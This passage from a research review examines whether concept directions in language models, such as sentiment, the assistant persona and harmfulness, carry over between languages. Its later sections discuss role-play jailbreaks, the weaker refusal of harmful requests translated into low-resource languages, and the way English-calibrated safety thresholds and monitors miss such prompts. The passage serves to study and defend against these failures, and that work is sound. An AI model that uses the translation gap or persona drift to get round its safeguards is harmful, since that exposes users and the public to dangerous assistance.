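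The two directions also differed in strength. The researchers multiplied the English direction by 0.5 and the pooled one by 0.75 or 1, the settings that worked best on a separate set of prompts. Since 0.5 was the lowest value they tried, a smaller multiplier might have worked better for the English direction. For Hausa in Gemma, the original success rates were 54.6% with the English direction and 58.9% with the pooled one. To check how much strength mattered, the researchers gave the English direction the same length, multiplier, layers and neurons as the pooled one, and its success rate rose to 56.5%. The remaining gap of 2.4 points wasn't statistically significant, although the difference in sentiment alone was.

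The pooled list also includes words from each target language, so its advantage may come partly from those words rather than from a language-general part that would also help in a language outside the list.

### Why similar directions steered so differently

In all three models, the English and Javanese directions were very similar, but this didn't predict how well the English direction steered Javanese text.

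| Model | Cosine similarity, English and Javanese | Success in Javanese with the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.983 | 37.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.968 | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.912 | 10.2% |

One reason may be that the cosines seem to cover all the neurons, while the researchers steered with only some of them. Pushing along a full direction tended to produce gibberish, so they pushed only the neurons that best distinguished positive from negative words. In Llama, the full direction had a length of up to about 25, while the selected part was shorter than 2.5, or only about 1% of the squared length. Even if the selected parts of two directions were exact opposites, the full directions could still have a cosine of 0.98.

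The rest of the direction may have little to do with sentiment. Language models often give the first token of a text a very large activation that barely depends on what the text says. The researchers averaged over all the tokens in each word, so if negative words tend to have more tokens than positive ones, some of this activation would end up in every language's direction and make the directions look alike. This would also fit the finding that the direction in Llama reached its full length by layer 1 and hardly changed until the last layers.

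The directions also differ in length. In Llama, the Javanese direction was shorter than 5, compared with about 24 for Chinese and slightly less for English. A push scaled to the English direction is therefore very large relative to the Javanese one. Laurent and colleagues think this is why strong pushes made the models produce repetitive or meaningless text in Javanese.

### Output in the wrong language

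Many continuations had the right sentiment but were in the wrong language. These figures are for the pooled direction:

| Model and target language | Right sentiment (%) | Right language (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, Icelandic | 68.8 | 96.6 | 66.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, Sundanese | 63.7 | 46.1 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, Japanese | 43.2 | 43.3 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Javanese | 31.2 | 33.5 | 4.2 |

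Weaker models may drift out of Javanese or Sundanese without any steering, and Laurent and colleagues don't report how often unsteered text stays in the right language. But the choice of steering direction clearly affects drift, since Qwen stayed in Japanese 57.5% of the time with the English direction and only 43.3% with the pooled one. The pooled direction produced the right sentiment more often, but the extra language errors cancelled out the gain.

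Language offsets could leak into a pooled direction if some languages supply a larger share of the positive words than of the negative ones. The lists are translations of the same English words, so the shares should be close. However, when a word appeared in several languages, Laurent and colleagues kept only the first copy, which could have made the shares slightly unequal. Even a small imbalance matters if the language offsets are much larger than the concept. Such a leak would make positive steering push the output towards some languages and negative steering push it away from them. They average the results of positive and negative steering, so their results can't confirm the leak.

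A leaked offset can't fully explain this, because the English-only direction contains no offset, yet only 29.9% of Llama's Javanese continuations with that direction were in Javanese. The language-dependent part of the English direction may favour English wording. Simply disturbing the model can also have this effect, since pushing random neurons often changed the language or produced gibberish.

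### Emotion across languages

Emotion is a finer distinction than sentiment, since anger and sadness are both unpleasant. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, used synthetic sentences that express the same neutral content with different emotions, and found the directions along which the activations varied most. They then compared each emotion's average activation in these sentences with its average in eight human-written datasets, including English tweets, German plays, Hindi short stories and French texts for children.

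The match was about as good in other languages as in English. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosine was 0.93 for the English datasets and 0.94 for the others. The gap was largest in the base version of OLMo 2, where the averages were 0.88 for English and 0.83 for the others. Linear classifiers that used only the emotional directions were 39 to 47% accurate in English, depending on the model, and 40 to 45% accurate in the other languages.

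To interpret the cosines, we would also need to compare different emotions, such as joy in Hindi stories and anger in the synthetic sentences. If those averages were almost as similar, a cosine of 0.94 would mean little. Genre also varies with language, so we can't use the results to rank the languages. They do suggest that the emotion directions stay similar across large changes in genre and language.

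Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, tested whether a model's features could predict how people rate words for valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how calm or excited). They collected sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B that were active on words related to 26 emotions, separately in English and Chinese. They then used these features to predict human ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words.

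Features found in both the English and Chinese sets predicted the ratings about as well as all the features together, and better than features in neither set. A predictor trained in one language also worked in the other, though less accurately. Valence was easier to predict than arousal.

English and Chinese speakers may rate a word and its translation differently, which could explain some of the loss between languages. The sets of emotion features were also very broad. In one configuration, the English set contained 8,249 of about 16,000 features, so the overlap probably included many features that are active on all sorts of words. The predictor was a set of decision trees, so its success doesn't show that the languages share a single direction. Wu and colleagues also steered the models' emotional tone, but they used separate vectors for each language, so those experiments don't test transfer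 between languages.

### Reading many concepts in an unseen language

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) tested on a much larger scale how well directions can be read in a new language. Two language models wrote over two million stories in English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish and German for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as formality and casualness. In each language, the two sides of a pair had the same number of stories, so the language offsets cancel.

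The direction had a median AUROC between 0.997 and 0.999 in three models when tested on a language that was not used to compute it. This is very strong transfer, but all five languages are high-resource and all the stories were produced the same way. Real texts in a lower-resource language such as Swahili would be a much harder test.

The experiment also shows that cosines can be unreliable when directions come from few texts. With eight stories per side, two independent extractions of the same direction had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, even though these directions separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. With 128 stories per side, the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. A cosine of 0.4 between two languages' directions could therefore be entirely due to small samples.

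### Figurative language: good sources and responsive targets

Liu and colleagues tested whether steering transfers between languages in 408 combinations of model, source language, target language and figure of speech. On average, steering with a direction from another language raised the share of continuations with the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%. The share rose by a statistically significant amount in 233 combinations and fell by a statistically significant amount in six.

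The gains differed greatly between figures of speech, but so did the gains from steering with the target language's own direction. All gains are in percentage points. The last column shows the average of the published results over models and languages.

| Figure of speech | Without steering (%) | Gain, direction from another language | Gain, own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 32.2 | 17.2 | 17.8 |
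| Idiom | 5.8 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Irony | 2.6 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Sarcasm | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

For metaphor, a direction from another language worked almost as well as the language's own. For idioms, it achieved about four-fifths of the gain from the language's own direction, which is surprising because most idioms are particular to one language. The direction probably makes the model more likely to use an idiom, and later layers then select one in the target language. Sarcasm seems to transfer worst, but even a language's own sarcasm direction barely worked, so we can't tell how much of it the languages share.

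Much of the shared effect isn't specific to one figure of speech. In a control with English and Chinese targets, Liu and colleagues averaged the other languages' directions for the other figures of speech. This raised the rate from 16.1% to 22.8%, while averaging directions for the intended figure raised it to 25.3%. Almost three-quarters of that gain could therefore come from something more general, such as a push towards literary or informal writing.

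Differences in topic and genre can't explain all of the transfer. A small test on Qwen3-8B replaced the original examples with 50 pairs of metaphorical and literal sentences that had nearly the same meaning. The Chinese direction raised the rate of metaphor in English from 30% to 83%, and the English direction raised it in Chinese from 49% to 83%. However, across all the transfer tests on Qwen3-8B, steering also raised the share of continuations that were mostly incoherent or worse from 1.5% to 20.9%.

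Languages that provide good directions don't necessarily respond well to steering, as the earlier results for Bengali and German suggested. The next table shows each language's average gain as a source of directions for the other languages and as a target for theirs. It covers metaphor, idiom and irony, which were available in all six languages.

| Language | Qwen3-8B, source | Qwen3-8B, target | Ministral-3-8B, source | Ministral-3-8B, target |
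|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.2 | 20.4 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Chinese | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Bengali | 22.6 | −0.7 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| Spanish | 9.5 | 14.0 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Italian | 16.5 | 11.8 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| German | 6.7 | 19.4 | 5.9 | 11.6 |

Bengali was the best source language in both models. English was one of the weakest, although it was the source of Schut and colleagues' most effective topic vectors. Part of Bengali's lead in Qwen3-8B comes from how the averages are calculated. Bengali was the least responsive target, and every source language's average includes it except Bengali's own. But leaving Bengali out as a target would raise the English average only from 7.2 to about 9.

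The examples may explain more of it, because they came from different datasets in each language, and a more literary dataset could give a stronger general push towards figurative writing. If so, how well a language works as a source depends partly on its dataset, and how well it responds as a target depends on what the model can write in that language. This would explain why Bengali responded much better in Ministral, which also follows direct requests for figurative Bengali more often.

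### Grammaticality

Grammaticality is a property of form, whereas steering figurative language depends on style and cultural knowledge. Grammatical rules differ between languages, but a model could still use a shared representation for "something is wrong with this sentence".

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained logistic probes on 50,000 English sentences and copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They tested the probes on human-designed sets of good and bad sentences in six other languages. For comparison, they used the model's average log-probability per token, since ungrammatical text is often improbable. The table shows the AUROC.

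| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, probe | Llama-3.1-8B, probability | Gemma-2-9B, probe | Gemma-2-9B, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Dutch | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Italian | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Russian | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Japanese | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The English probes beat probability in every case, but most of their scores are modest. Both models' probes reached about 0.8 on one English test set. The lower scores on other test sets may not be due to language alone, because the sets contain different kinds of errors. In Dutch, probability did better than the probes at choosing between two almost identical sentences. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well than the English ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the large share of English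 in the training data.

*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) found that how well English grammaticality probes transfer to other languages depends strongly on the model. Li and Kim trained difference-in-means probes on English and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese. They counted a probe as successful on a type of error if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels and the gap was at least 5 percentage points. In two Llama models, English probes succeeded almost as often as probes trained on the target language, but in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B they succeeded much less often.

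Li and Kim link the Llama result to explicit training on multilingual text. That doesn't explain the result for Qwen3-4B, which was also trained on many languages, but the choice of layer might. Li and Kim used only the last layer, where a model produces words in a particular language, whereas Wang and colleagues picked the layer that worked best on English data, usually one in the middle. Li and Kim also measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, and a shift in scores between languages can lower that accuracy.

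### Kinds of concept, reading and steering

| Concept | Languages | Models | Test | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (Laurent and colleagues) | 11 | Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B | Steering with English or pooled word lists | Pooling gains 1.4 to 2.5 points in the middle group | Strength; target language is in the pool |
| Emotion (Reichman and colleagues) | 6 | Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo 2, Ministral | Similarity to synthetic emotions | Cosine 0.84–0.94 in English, 0.83–0.94 elsewhere | Genre varies with language |
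| Emotion ratings (Wu and colleagues) | 2 | Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B | Predicting human ratings | Transfer works, but less well than within a language | Very broad feature sets |
| 1,036 pairs of opposites (Scherbakov and colleagues) | 5 | Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Reading in an unseen language | Median AUROC 0.997–0.999 | Synthetic stories with one recipe |
| Figurative language (Liu and colleagues) | 6 | Qwen3-8B and 32B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B | Steering from another language | 12.1% to 20.4% | General literary style |
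| Grammaticality (Wang and colleagues) | 7 | Llama 3 and Gemma 2, two sizes each | Reading with English probes | AUROC 0.57–0.83 outside English | Different errors in each test set |
| Grammaticality (Li and Kim) | 6 | Two Llama, two OLMo, one Qwen3 | Reading with English probes | Small loss in Llama, large in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B | Last layer only; fixed threshold |

The tests differ too much for a comparison between rows to show which kind of concept languages share most. The gap between near-perfect transfer on synthetic stories and an AUROC of 0.6 on subtle errors in Chinese grammar partly reflects how hard the two tasks are. The figures of speech are the fairest comparison because they were tested on the same models with mostly the same procedure. Among them, idioms and irony transferred about equally well relative to their own-language gains.

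A direction that reads a concept correctly in another language may still fail to steer the model there, because the model must also be able to express the concept in that language without switching to another one. Steering can also work where reading fails. In Rahbar's experiment, even languages whose own grammaticality probes failed supplied useful steering directions.

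## The assistant persona in 31 languages

Besides properties of a text, such as sentiment and irony, a direction can track how the model is behaving, for example whether it is answering as the usual helpful assistant or speaking as a ghost. Developers train chat models to play the assistant by default, and a model that drops this character gives harmful answers more often. Yoo and colleagues tested whether the direction that separates the assistant from other characters is the same in 31 languages.

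### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extracted this direction in English as follows:

1. They drew up a list of 275 characters, such as a jester, a consultant and a ghost, with five instructions for playing each one.
2. The model answered 240 questions under each instruction. It also answered them as itself.
3. Another model judged which answers were fully in character. The researchers averaged the activations of those answers for each character, and separately averaged the activations of the default answers.
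4. They subtracted the mean of the characters' averages from the default average.

The resulting difference in means points from role-play towards the default assistant. Lu and colleagues found a similar direction when they looked for the one along which the characters varied most, without labelling the assistant (cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer in all three models). Steering along the axis also changed the models' behaviour. When Qwen3-32B was told to act as an economist and steered away from the assistant end, it gave its birthplace as São Paulo. Steering models towards the assistant end made them less likely to give harmful answers when prompted to play a villain.

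Part of the axis seems to exist before chat training. When the researchers steered base models with the axis from the chat versions, the models increasingly described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. A model may therefore have less material for this character in a language with little training text.

### One axis per language

Yoo and colleagues repeated the extraction in each language with Qwen3-32B. They used a random sample of 30 characters and 50 questions, mostly everyday ones about friendship, work or happiness, and had GPT-5.6 Sol translate everything. The smaller sample was enough in English, where the new axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the original.

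At layer 32 of 64, the cosines between the English Assistant Axis and those of the other languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. The squared cosine is the share of an axis's squared length that lies along the English axis, which is 83% for Spanish and 14% for Swahili. The refusal directions that Wang and colleagues described as nearly parallel came mostly from high-resource languages, whose Assistant Axes are also fairly similar.

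The researchers then correlated each language's share of Common Crawl with three quantities: the cosine with English, the strength (the length of the axis), and the default position (the score of the model's average default answer on the English axis). They did the same for two other models.

| Model | Cosine with English | Strength | Default position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.774 | 0.904 | 0.831 |
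| Gemma 2 27B | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.862 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.482 | 0.529 | 0.657 |

All the correlations are positive and statistically significant, though clearly weaker in Llama. The more detailed tests cover only Qwen3-32B.

The other languages' axes are closer to one another, on average, than to the English axis. Excluding Chinese, which is unusual, the remaining 29 had an average cosine of 0.785 with one another and 0.747 with English, the latter calculated from the published averages. If each language differed from English in its own unrelated way, the cosine between two of them would be about the product of their cosines with English, or roughly 0.56 on average. The other languages' axes therefore share something that the English axis lacks. This could be a real feature of how Qwen3-32B behaves outside English, or it could come from the prompts, because one model translated all the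 non-English prompts, while the English ones are originals.

### How much of the difference is noise

Two extractions in English had a cosine of 0.969, and two in Swahili had a cosine of 0.886. We can use these figures to estimate what the English–Swahili cosine would be without sampling noise. Suppose each extracted axis is the true axis plus an error perpendicular to it. The error makes the extracted axis longer without adding to its overlap with the other language's axis, so it lowers the cosine. If the errors are independent, dividing by the square root of the product of the two repeat cosines undoes this:

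0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41

The angle between the axes shrinks only from 68 to 66 degrees. If the two languages had the same axis, noise of this size would still leave a cosine of 0.93. Noise alone would explain the result only if the cosine between two Swahili extractions had been as low as about 0.15.

The errors may not be fully independent, because the extractions in both languages used the same characters and questions. An unrepresentative question could shift both axes in the same direction, which would raise the measured cosine and make 0.41 slightly too high. The correction also doesn't account for errors that recur in every extraction, such as a mistranslated instruction.

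### Failed role-plays, tokens and translations

Qwen3-32B was worse at staying in character in low-resource languages. The judge rated 82% of role-play answers as fully in character in high-resource languages, 68% in medium-resource languages and 38% in low-resource ones. The low-resource axes were therefore extracted from fewer answers, which makes them noisier. But noise lengthens an extracted axis on average, so it can't explain why these axes are shorter.

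Yoo and colleagues also recomputed every axis from all the answers, without filtering them by the judge. The correlations with Common Crawl share barely changed (0.774 for the cosine and 0.908 for strength). Using all the answers removes the problem of unequal numbers but creates another for strength. If the failed role-plays resemble default answers, including them pulls the role-play average towards the default and shortens the axis most in low-resource languages. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole trend, since it appears with and without the filter. The judge may still be less reliable in Swahili than in English.

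Some of the apparent effect of resource level on direction may come from how the tokeniser splits the text. The number of tokens per character had a correlation of −0.875 with the cosine, which is stronger than the correlation with Common Crawl share. When both were included in one regression, both remained significant predictors of the cosine, with similar weights, but only Common Crawl share remained significant for strength. Similarity of vocabulary to English had no significant effect once the regression included Common Crawl share.

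No native speaker checked the translations. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), which compares the advice that models give in different languages, used back-translation to keep only the prompts whose meaning had changed very little, then repeated the analysis. The number of prompts that passed ranged from 139 in Japanese to 463 in Spanish, and the main differences kept their direction. Applying the same filter to the Swahili prompts would help show whether the low cosine depends on poor translations.

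The choice of characters also matters. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar method for extracting directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. Yoo and colleagues used this method to contrast the assistant with only five characters from the far end of the axis. The table gives average cosines.

| Resource level | Assistant Axis and its English version | Persona vector and its English version | Axis and persona vector in the same language |
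|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.846 | 0.918 | 0.771 |
| Medium | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.737 |
| Low | 0.577 | 0.713 | 0.596 |

Both methods put the resource levels in the same order, which is good evidence for the trend. But the persona vectors are more alike across languages than the axes are, and in high-resource languages, changing the method altered the direction more than changing the language did. The gap between resource levels also narrows in later layers. A figure such as 0.378 therefore applies only to one way of defining the assistant, at one layer.

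### Why an English threshold acts on every other language

Lu and colleagues used the axis for a safety measure called activation capping. If an activation's score on the axis falls below a threshold, the method adds just enough of the axis to bring the score up to the threshold. With a threshold of 20, for example, an activation that scores 14 is raised by 6, and one that scores 22 is unchanged. With the best settings, capping cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four tests of ability.

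The threshold was the 25th percentile of the scores in a large sample of English answers, which was close to the default assistant's average score. Even a small downward shift in another language therefore takes the average below the threshold. Yoo and colleagues found that in Qwen3-32B, English was the only language whose average default state lay above the threshold. In the other 30, capping would push the model even when it was behaving normally, and would push it most in low-resource languages.

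Yoo and colleagues suggest that the default state in low-resource languages is already closer to role-play. The scores alone don't establish this, because they include the language offset. If Swahili shifts all activations down the English axis, the default assistant will score low even if it is as far from role-play in Swahili as it is in English. We would need to score Swahili role-plays on the same axis to tell these cases apart.

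The researchers measured how far activations move along the English axis when a jailbreak succeeds. Relative to the typical length of an activation, the distance averaged 0.080 in two high-resource languages and 0.057 in three low-resource ones. They take this to mean that a smaller shift is enough to jailbreak the model in low-resource languages. However, the lower the cosine between a language's own axis and the English axis, the less a shift along the language's own axis shows up in this measurement. The average distance in low-resource languages is 71% of that in high-resource ones, and the average cosine is 68%. Activations may therefore move about as far along a language's own axis in both groups. This comparison is rough because the distances and cosines were averaged over different sets of languages.

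### The Chinese exception

The Chinese axis is the longest, but its cosine with the English axis is only 0.621, despite Chinese's large share of Common Crawl. Even if the Chinese axis were as noisy as the Swahili one, correcting for noise would raise its cosine with English only to 0.67. Its average cosine with the other 29 languages is 0.509. Yet the Chinese default state scores higher on the English axis than that of any other non-English language.

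The Chinese assistant vector is long partly because activations in general are longest in Chinese. The rest of its length may come from the extra Chinese text that Qwen was probably trained on, which may make its portrayals of the assistant and other characters more distinct. More training data would not by itself explain why the vector also points in a different direction.

Yoo and colleagues propose that political censorship gave the Chinese assistant an extra component of rule-following. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that Qwen3-32B often makes false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answers correctly, so it has the knowledge. But their example questions are in English, and if censorship training also affects English answers, it is less clear why it would change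 only the Chinese axis.

Other studies show that the prompt's language does affect political answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that Chinese-developed models shift from refusing to deflecting when users ask in Chinese. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) reports that on issues related to China, the prompt's language influences political bias more than the developer's country does. For refusals, *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* found that the developer's country matters more. All the models it covers, including those from outside China, refused political questions more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and other developers was larger than the gap between languages. Because the language effect also appears in models from outside China, it may come from the training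 text. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) supports this, since it found that commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's institutions in Chinese.

None of these studies measured the Assistant Axis, and its 50 questions hardly touch on censored subjects. The censorship explanation therefore holds only if narrow political training changed the assistant's whole character in Chinese. Qwen3-32B never gave fully harmful help in Chinese under the jailbreak that Yoo and colleagues tested, which would fit stricter training, but that training need not have been political.

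The researchers also used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a direction makes the model more likely to say later, to find words associated with each axis. In 26 languages, the first word it selected for the assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies". In Chinese, the assistant end included "adherence", which the researchers connect with rule-following. But the highest-scoring word at that end was "erotik", so one apt word from the list is weak evidence. The words at the role-playing end were "really", "pretty", "maybe" and "guys" in Chinese, but mostly Chinese literary words such as "eternal" in most other languages. This could equally be a difference in style. Finding the same exception in Gemma or Llama would count against an explanation based on Qwen's training.

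### Do persona directions transfer?

Steering with a language's own axis had a slightly larger average effect on how often Qwen3-32B gave harmful help than steering with the English axis. Cosines do not reliably predict the size of a steering effect, so the difference could be small even though the cosines were low. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, tested directions from five languages in three models. Ministral's directions were the most alike across languages, with an average cosine of 0.90, but they had the smallest effects, about 6 percentage points, partly because only weak steering was admissible. Qwen's directions changed behaviour by 64 points in other languages, slightly more than in their own.

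Transfer between two languages can also work better one way than the other. Yoo and colleagues cite a finding by Kim and Kang (2026) that persona vectors for evil transfer better from high-resource to low-resource languages than the reverse. Ivanova found a similar asymmetry for refusal, as removing the Bashkir direction left compliance with harmful English requests at only 6%. The angle between two directions is the same both ways, so the asymmetry must have another cause, such as a weaker or less accurate direction in the source language, or a target language in which the model responds more readily. But low-resource languages aren't always poor sources, since the best directions for figurative language came from Bengali.

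*Personality Vector* (2025) reports that personality changes learned from English dialogue also worked in a Korean and a Chinese model. This shows that a personality can carry over between languages, but it doesn't show that the activation directions match, because the paper's vectors are changes to the models' weights.

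## Why safety behaviour is weaker in low-resource languages

Chat models refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in English, and people can exploit this gap by translating harmful requests. The models may not detect the harm at all in these languages, or may detect it so weakly that the activations of harmful and harmless requests overlap. They may also detect it about as well as in English but fail to use that information to refuse, much as small models failed to use all the information about truth that a probe could read in Arabic. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that safety training can degrade outside English.

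The way to fix weak safety behaviour in a language depends on its cause. If the model's activations contain no sign that a request is harmful, the model needs more training in that language. If the sign is present but too weak to trigger a refusal, an engineer may be able to correct for that without retraining.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | AUROC in the language | Position of the scores | Effect of adding the harmfulness direction |
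|---|---|---|---|
| No recognition | About 0.5, even for a probe trained in the language | The same for harmful and harmless requests | Refusal rises equally for harmful and harmless requests |
| Weak recognition | Between 0.5 and the English value | Overlapping | Refusal returns, but the model also refuses more harmless requests |
| Recognition without action | Close to the English value | Well separated, but possibly all too low | Refusal returns if the scores were too low, but not if the later layers don't respond |

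As with grammaticality, an English probe's failure in Swahili wouldn't settle the matter, so a researcher also needs a probe trained on Swahili.

Steering is a poor test of whether a model recognises harmful requests, because the researcher supplies the signal that the model may have failed to produce. Faruna steered Llama-3.1-70B along an English direction and raised its refusal of harmful requests by 96 to 100 percentage points in Yoruba, Igala, Igbo and Hausa. The later layers can therefore turn that direction into a refusal in these languages. But Faruna didn't measure how often this model refused harmless requests, so any of the three explanations could still be true. Failed steering is more informative, since it suggests a problem in the later layers. Ivanova's partial success in Bashkir and Tajik falls between these cases.

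### Refusal and harmfulness scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues tested the explanations on three chat models. They extended the PolyRefuse prompts to 23 languages: ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, and GPT-4o-mini classified each answer as a refusal or not. The table gives the percentage of requests refused.

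| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

The drop depends heavily on the model. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests and Qwen only 22.9%.

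To test whether the models detected the harm, the researchers used the harmfulness direction pooled from the ten high-resource languages, at the layer where removing it reduced refusal most. Removing it at that layer cut refusal of harmful requests in high-resource languages to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the direction influences refusal.

The same direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most of them, including several in which the model answered most harmful requests, and even the lowest was far above chance. The models must therefore encode at least some information about whether these prompts are harmful.

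Harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores on average than in high-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse. When the researchers added the direction to Qwen's activations, refusal in low-resource languages recovered, but they had to add more of it for refusal to peak. Aziz and colleagues conclude that these models currently fail more because they don't act on harmfulness than because they don't represent it.

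As in the earlier worked example, the lower scores could come from the language offset or from a weaker harmfulness signal, which would be a form of weak recognition. A weaker signal is plausible because the assistant direction is also shorter in languages with less training text.

The models also refused more harmless requests in low-resource languages, about 10% compared with about 1% in high-resource languages. This suggests more than a downward shift in all scores, which should have made such refusals less common. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished between them.

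An AUROC of 0.85 is also consistent with weak recognition. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of the same width, the two averages are about 3.3 standard deviations apart at an AUROC of 0.99, but only about 1.5 apart at 0.85.

### Resetting the threshold with a few examples

Suppose a monitor flags prompts that score above 5, a threshold chosen using English prompts. In Swahili, a known harmful prompt scores 4 and a known harmless one scores 1, so the monitor misses the harmful prompt. A threshold of 2.5 would classify both correctly, and probably most other Swahili prompts too, if scores don't vary much among harmful prompts or among harmless ones.

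One or two examples of each kind can be enough because only one number, the threshold, has to change. Aziz and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score on the labelled examples. Computing a new direction from the same examples usually worked less well because it requires estimating thousands of numbers.

The researchers then built a classifier that uses ten directions, one from each high-resource language, instead of their average. A logistic probe combines a prompt's scores on these directions. If the classifier flags a prompt as harmful, the method adds the pooled harmfulness direction while the model answers. Otherwise it removes that direction, which makes a refusal less likely.

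Refusal selectivity is the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless requests refused. Without steering, the models' average selectivity in the six low-resource languages was 34.0. The new steering method raised it to 54.5, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language. Of two earlier steering methods given the same data, CAST left selectivity almost unchanged at 33.6, and AdaSteer lowered it to 6.8 by making the models refuse 52.8% of harmless requests.

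The next table shows selectivity for each model.

| Model | No steering | Classifier trained on high-resource data only | With 32 target-language examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

In Qwen and Gemma, most of the gain came without any examples from the target language, but in Llama the method made results worse unless it used such examples.

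The remaining failures also differed between models. In Gemma, the classifier missed 93.7% of the harmful prompts that the model still answered, so a better classifier could fix most of these failures. In Qwen, the classifier flagged 67.8% of such prompts, but the model answered them despite being pushed toward refusal. The worst case was Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts, but 52.1% of all harmful prompts were flagged but not refused.

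Qwen seems to recognise harmful requests without refusing them, but it may have been unable to write a refusal in Amharic. The judge was told to count garbled answers as non-refusals, and native speakers who read Qwen2.5's Amharic answers for Oppong and colleagues found severely corrupted text. The size of the push was also based on scores in high-resource languages, so a larger push might have worked better in Amharic.

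### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Like the refusal directions, the pooled harmfulness direction may partly track the type of request, because PolyRefuse's harmless prompts are ordinary instructions. Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts translated by native speakers. The best classifier for Gemma had a balanced accuracy of 0.933, but the harmless prompts in this test still came from PolyRefuse.

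Balani and Panda repeated the probing test with XSTest. This dataset contains harmless requests that sound harmful, such as questions about "killing" a computer process, and harmful requests with similar wording. Their paper describes both groups as safe, which appears to be a mistake. The table gives the AUROC of logistic probes trained on English.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, plainly harmless prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, similar wording | Aya-Expanse-8B, similar wording |
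|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The probes seem to work well in every language when harmful prompts are compared with plainly harmless ones. When the harmless prompts are worded like the harmful ones, the probes do much worse in Telugu and Swahili and are close to chance in Amharic.

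Poor translation doesn't fully explain the drop. Back-translations of the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts matched the English originals about equally well, yet Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The number of tokens per word may explain more of it. Resource level was no longer a significant predictor after controlling for both translation quality and token counts. However, nine languages are too few to separate these causes. Hindi also doesn't fit the token explanation, because it needs about as many tokens as Amharic in Qwen but its AUROC fell much less.

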